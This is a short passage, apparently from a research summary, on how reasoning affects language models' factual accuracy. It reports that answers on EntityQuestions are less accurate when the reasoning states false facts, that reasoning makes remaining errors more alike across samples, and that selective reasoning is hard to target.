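Reasoning can also lead a model to a wrong answer. On EntityQuestions, 71% of answers were correct when every fact in the reasoning was correct, but only 32% when at least one was false. Part of this gap arises because models state more false facts on hard questions, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared different attempts at the same question. Reasoning also tends to make the errors it doesn't fix more alike across samples, so voting is less likely to expose them.

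Reasoning on every question is wasteful, since Calderon and colleagues found that only 10% to 20% of facts need it. To reason selectively, a model would have to recognise which facts those are. For the last row of the table, the researchers found the attempts with no false facts by having Gemini 2.5 Flash check each fact with web search, but a system with web access could often just look up the answer.
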